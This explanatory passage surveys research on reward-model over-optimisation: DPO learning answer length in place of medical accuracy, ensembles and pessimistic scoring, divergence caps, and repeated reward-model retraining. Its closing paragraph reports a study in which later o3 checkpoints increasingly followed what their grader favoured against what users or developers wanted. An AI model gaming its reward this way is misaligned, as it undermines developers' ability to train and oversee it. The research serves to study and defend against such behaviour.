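
Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find the best N for each proxy. A developer with 300 expert verdicts has no gold model, so they can't find the best N this way. The researchers list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

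### When training rewards style

A medical example shows how a model can fit its preference data without becoming more correct. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applies direct preference optimisation (DPO) to models that answer questions about medical images. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's implied score depends on how much more likely training has made it.

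Because expert comparisons are expensive, developers of medical models often treat the reference answer from an existing dataset as the winner and the model's answer as the loser. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while models write longer explanations. A model trained this way copied the length of the references. It became better at telling winners from losers, but its medical accuracy hardly changed.

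The researchers then had language models rewrite the pairs so that both answers kept the model's own style and only the clinically wrong words differed. The table shows accuracy on open-ended questions from two radiology datasets. All the trained versions used DPO.

| Training pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.5% | 40.5% |
| Reference answer against model answer | 47.8% | 38.9% |
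| Both in the model's style | 55.4% | 39.5% |
| Both in the reference style | 52.4% | 44.2% |

Matching the styles helped on both datasets, but which style worked better depended on the dataset. On VQA-RAD, using the model's own style still left accuracy slightly below its starting point. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, so the small differences may not be meaningful.

The researchers also measured which words earned the reward in chest X-ray reports. They compared DPO with two other methods, including their own, which rewards only the words that differ. Of the three methods, DPO gave the largest reward to the medical words in 14% of correct reports, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers' own method did so in 59%.

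More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have removed the shortcut, and the model would have scored well on a held-out set of them. Having experts correct only the wrong words in an answer does remove it, though pairs of original and corrected answers suit the Bradley–Terry model less well than pairs of independent answers.

### Using several reward models

One defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models give answer A scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and answer B scores of 1.0, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 4.0. B wins on the mean, 2.3 to 2.0, but A wins on the lowest score, 1.9 to 1.0, and on the mean minus half the variance,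 2.0 to 1.6.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design but flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N up to 12,500, averaging the ensemble's scores led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. Final quality was about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty on divergence to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

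Those reward models learned from 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds. Five models trained on the same 300 judgments will probably share many more errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, because some errors appear in every member. Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, but a developer who starts from one published model can't vary the pretraining seed.

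Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on the problem. If J models have errors with equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, v is 60% of the variance for one model, and with 100 models it is still just over 50%. Afrin and Shihab also show that, for errors with thin enough tails, the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality has a limit proportional to √(v ln N). This limit excludes errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally. By that formula, five such models at best-of-100 have the same limit as a single model at best-of-16.

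Disagreement within the ensemble can't reveal errors that all its members share. If all five models overrate an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better. Only outside evidence can separate the two cases, and one expert's ratings aren't enough to measure the shared error, because the calculation can't distinguish the expert's mistakes from the models'. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two independent sources of ratings, whose unrelated mistakes cancel out.

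### Pessimistic scores

A related defence lowers the score of any answer unlike those the experts judged. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can be necessary. In their example with only four possible answers, always choosing the one with the highest fitted score falls short of the best answer by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because an answer that appears in very few comparisons can get the highest score from one lucky win.

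In simplified form, their remedy is

pessimistic score = fitted score − c × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for combinations of features that the comparisons rarely covered. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.3, and answer B scores 2.4 with an uncertainty of 0.9. If c is 1, subtracting the uncertainty leaves A with 1.7 and B with 1.5, so the pessimistic method chooses A. In the four-answer example, this method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

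The guarantee depends on the comparisons covering the best kinds of answers. If no expert has judged an answer that recommends a new surgical technique, a pessimistic model will avoid recommending it even if it is the right choice. The method is also hard to apply exactly to a fine-tuned neural network, so Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including the common practice of keeping the optimised model close to the original.

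### Capping the divergence

A cap on K limits the damage from every kind of error, including errors that all the reward models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a loose cap is risky in reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength λ, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, that answer becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to the others when λ is 1, and 55 times when λ is 0.25. The paper also finds that best-of-N comes close to the greatest possible gain for a given divergence, while three common training methods fall well short.

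The formula also lets a developer preview the effect of training. The developer generates a few thousand answers from the original model, weights each by exp(score/λ), and sends experts some of those with the largest weights. If those are bad, the penalty is too weak. The preview can't cover answers that the original model almost never produces, but a long training run may teach the model to produce them.

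A cap on optimisation doesn't improve the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a divergence penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve true quality at a given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The most direct way to set a cap on N in best-of-N sampling is to have experts compare the selected answers with ordinary ones from the same system. If they prefer the selected answers in 70 of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, which is small enough to show that selection helps. Finding the best N takes many more comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the preference rate from 75% to 65% between two values of N, a project needs about 330 comparisons at each value. A project with a few hundred comparisons can therefore check one moderate value of N but can't measure how the preference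 rate changes across the whole range.

### Fresh verdicts during training

Another defence is to pause during training, collect verdicts on the system's new answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

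gold gain = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Fresh verdicts therefore add βd ln k. Four rounds add 1.39βd and 16 rounds add twice that, so most of the benefit comes early. The formula keeps α unchanged, so it predicts that fresh verdicts do not reduce the gain lost to regressional Goodhart.

It also assumes that each round's reward model is as good as the first. A developer who divides 300 comparisons into four rounds of 75 can't expect that, and would do better to retrain the model on all the comparisons collected so far. The first reward model will still be weak, so the first round should be short.

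The choice of pairs matters in each round. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study datasets that pair the best of several candidates with one of the others. They recommend more candidates when judgments are scarce, because the differences are then clearer. But someone has to find the best candidate, and an expert needs much longer to read eight technical answers than two.

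All these estimates assume that the system finds the reward model's errors only by chance. Gao and colleagues expected their formulas to stop holding once models could manipulate the proxy deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on versions of the o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted the opposite. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. A system with that tendency may find a specialist reward model's mistakes much faster than best-of-N would, and a divergence limit that was safe for an earlier model may not be safe for it.
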